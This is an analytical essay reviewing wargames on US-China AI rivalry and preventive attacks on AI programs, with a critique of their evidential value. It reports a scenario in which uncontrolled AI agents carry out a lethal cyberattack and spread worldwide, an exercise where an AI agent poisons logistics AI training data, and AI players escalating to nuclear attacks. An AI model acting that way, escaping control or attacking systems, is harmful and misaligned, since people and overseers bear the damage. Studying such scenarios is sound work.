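In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players have to respond before they know who did it. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times, starting in spring 2025. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 total places, and analysts from RAND and other organizations filled the rest. Only one group consisted entirely of officials.

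The players' advice depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If an AI was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

In this scenario, a U.S. government that blamed China in the first week would have begun confronting the country whose cooperation it needed most. The United States could hardly ask China for help while mobilizing against it near Taiwan. Some players also said they would lean toward more aggressive action if they could not rule out further attacks.

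They did find measures that made sense whoever was guilty, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems and isolating data centers that an attacker might have compromised. These would also be useful after suspected sabotage of an AI program, because the victim could protect itself without naming a culprit.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* summarizes another set of seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players were slow to identify who was responsible and struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack in time to respond. RAND wrote the Chinese attacks into the scenario, so the games are not evidence that China would choose them.

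### Newer games

Four months before CNAS called for an exercise on intervening against a Chinese AGI effort, RAND published a game on much the same subject. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces the game, Breakwater, which is about attacks on a competitor's AI program by military force, cyberattack or other means outside normal peacetime policy. The attacker might be trying to secure its own lead or to keep its rival from reaching AGI first.

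Breakwater addresses three questions: when competitors would resort to preventive attacks, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. These questions overlap with the conditions for preventive attack that Burdette and Demelash set out. RAND describes what it learned from early plays as "initial observations and hypotheses". The label is sensible because a game about preventive attack draws players' attention to an option they might not otherwise have considered.

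Another American exercise, *CSIS's Red Kraken*, tested how an attacker adapts. Members of two US House committees took part in the tabletop exercise on 21 July 2026, with an AI agent playing China. The agent first disrupted private contractors that move military supplies. While the American side was defending many possible targets, the agent attacked undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, including its training data and model inputs. The exercise illustrates how an attacker can corrupt an AI system without touching a data center, but it was about military logistics, so it can't show whether China would sabotage a frontier laboratory.

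### Who attacks first?

| Exercise | Who attacks or considers it | Means | Trigger | Who chose the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | China steals, then the United States attacks | Theft, then cyberattack | China's lag, then the theft | Authors |
| Intelligence Rising | Often the runner-up | Hacking, sometimes military force | Rival close to transformative AI | Players |
| Two Moonshots | Some American players urge aggressive action | Various | Chinese crash program and American AGI claim | No attack in the scenario |
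| Cyber Surprise | American players consider it | Sabotage or acquisition of the model | Chinese lead in cyber AI and attacks of uncertain origin | Players |
| Societal Warfare | China | Influence campaign, then physical attack | American unrest over AI | Authors |

In these scenarios and wargames, the attacker is usually a state that thinks it is losing, and it usually tries theft or hacking before bombs. Leaders rarely attack just to extend a comfortable lead. The closest examples are occasional games of Intelligence Rising that ended early because one side's hacking power had become overwhelming. In AI 2027, the leader attacks, but only after a theft. Burdette and Demelash thought a state that already had AGI would be the more likely attacker, but these exercises barely test that.

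### Evidence or shared assumptions?

The exercises are less independent than their number suggests. RAND's AGI center produced the Day After exercises, Breakwater and Tsunami. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (RAND, 2025) describes the last of these, a game about how AGI might change relations between states. Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew partly on their own tabletop exercises. The Intelligence Rising findings are the impressions of three facilitators who also designed the game, wrote the paper and compared notes throughout. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they reported "quite a few" rather than a count.

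Their players were also an unusual group. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI or AI governance or were training to do so. Nearly half of the games took place in Britain, and most players came from Europe or the United States. When they played China as careful about safety and reluctant to gamble, they were showing how Westerners interested in AI risk see China.

A game's rules can also produce conflict. Intelligence Rising gave each team conditions for victory, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as implicitly zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. It also has a last turn, so players who start a war near the end don't have to face the aftermath, as a real government would. The finding that chip shortages slow AI without stopping it is even weaker, because the facilitators decided how much damage each disruption did.

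An experiment with AI players shows that a stated goal can affect whether a crisis escalates. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published by War on the Rocks in September 2026, describes a simulated crisis between two nuclear-armed states. When the AI players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear attacks. The designers ran each version only a few times, and AI players may not behave like people. The result may still be relevant to wargames in which a human team wins by building AGI first, because that team has a similar instruction.

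The games' shared expectation that states will steal first and struggle to trace attacks is fairly well founded. American officials already accuse China of copying American models, and governments have taken months to identify the source of real cyberattacks. A desperate strike by the runner-up is much more doubtful, since Washington feared China's nuclear program in the 1960s but never attacked it.

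More runs would help, but designers would need many of them. If players chose sabotage in five of six independent runs of a game, the true rate for similar players could still be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. To test whether belief in a first-mover advantage causes aggression, designers could tell half the groups that AGI brings such an advantage and the other half that it doesn't. If the belief raised the share of groups choosing sabotage from 40% to 60%, designers would need about 95 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, they would have measured only behavior in a two-hour game, and people might act differently when making real decisions.
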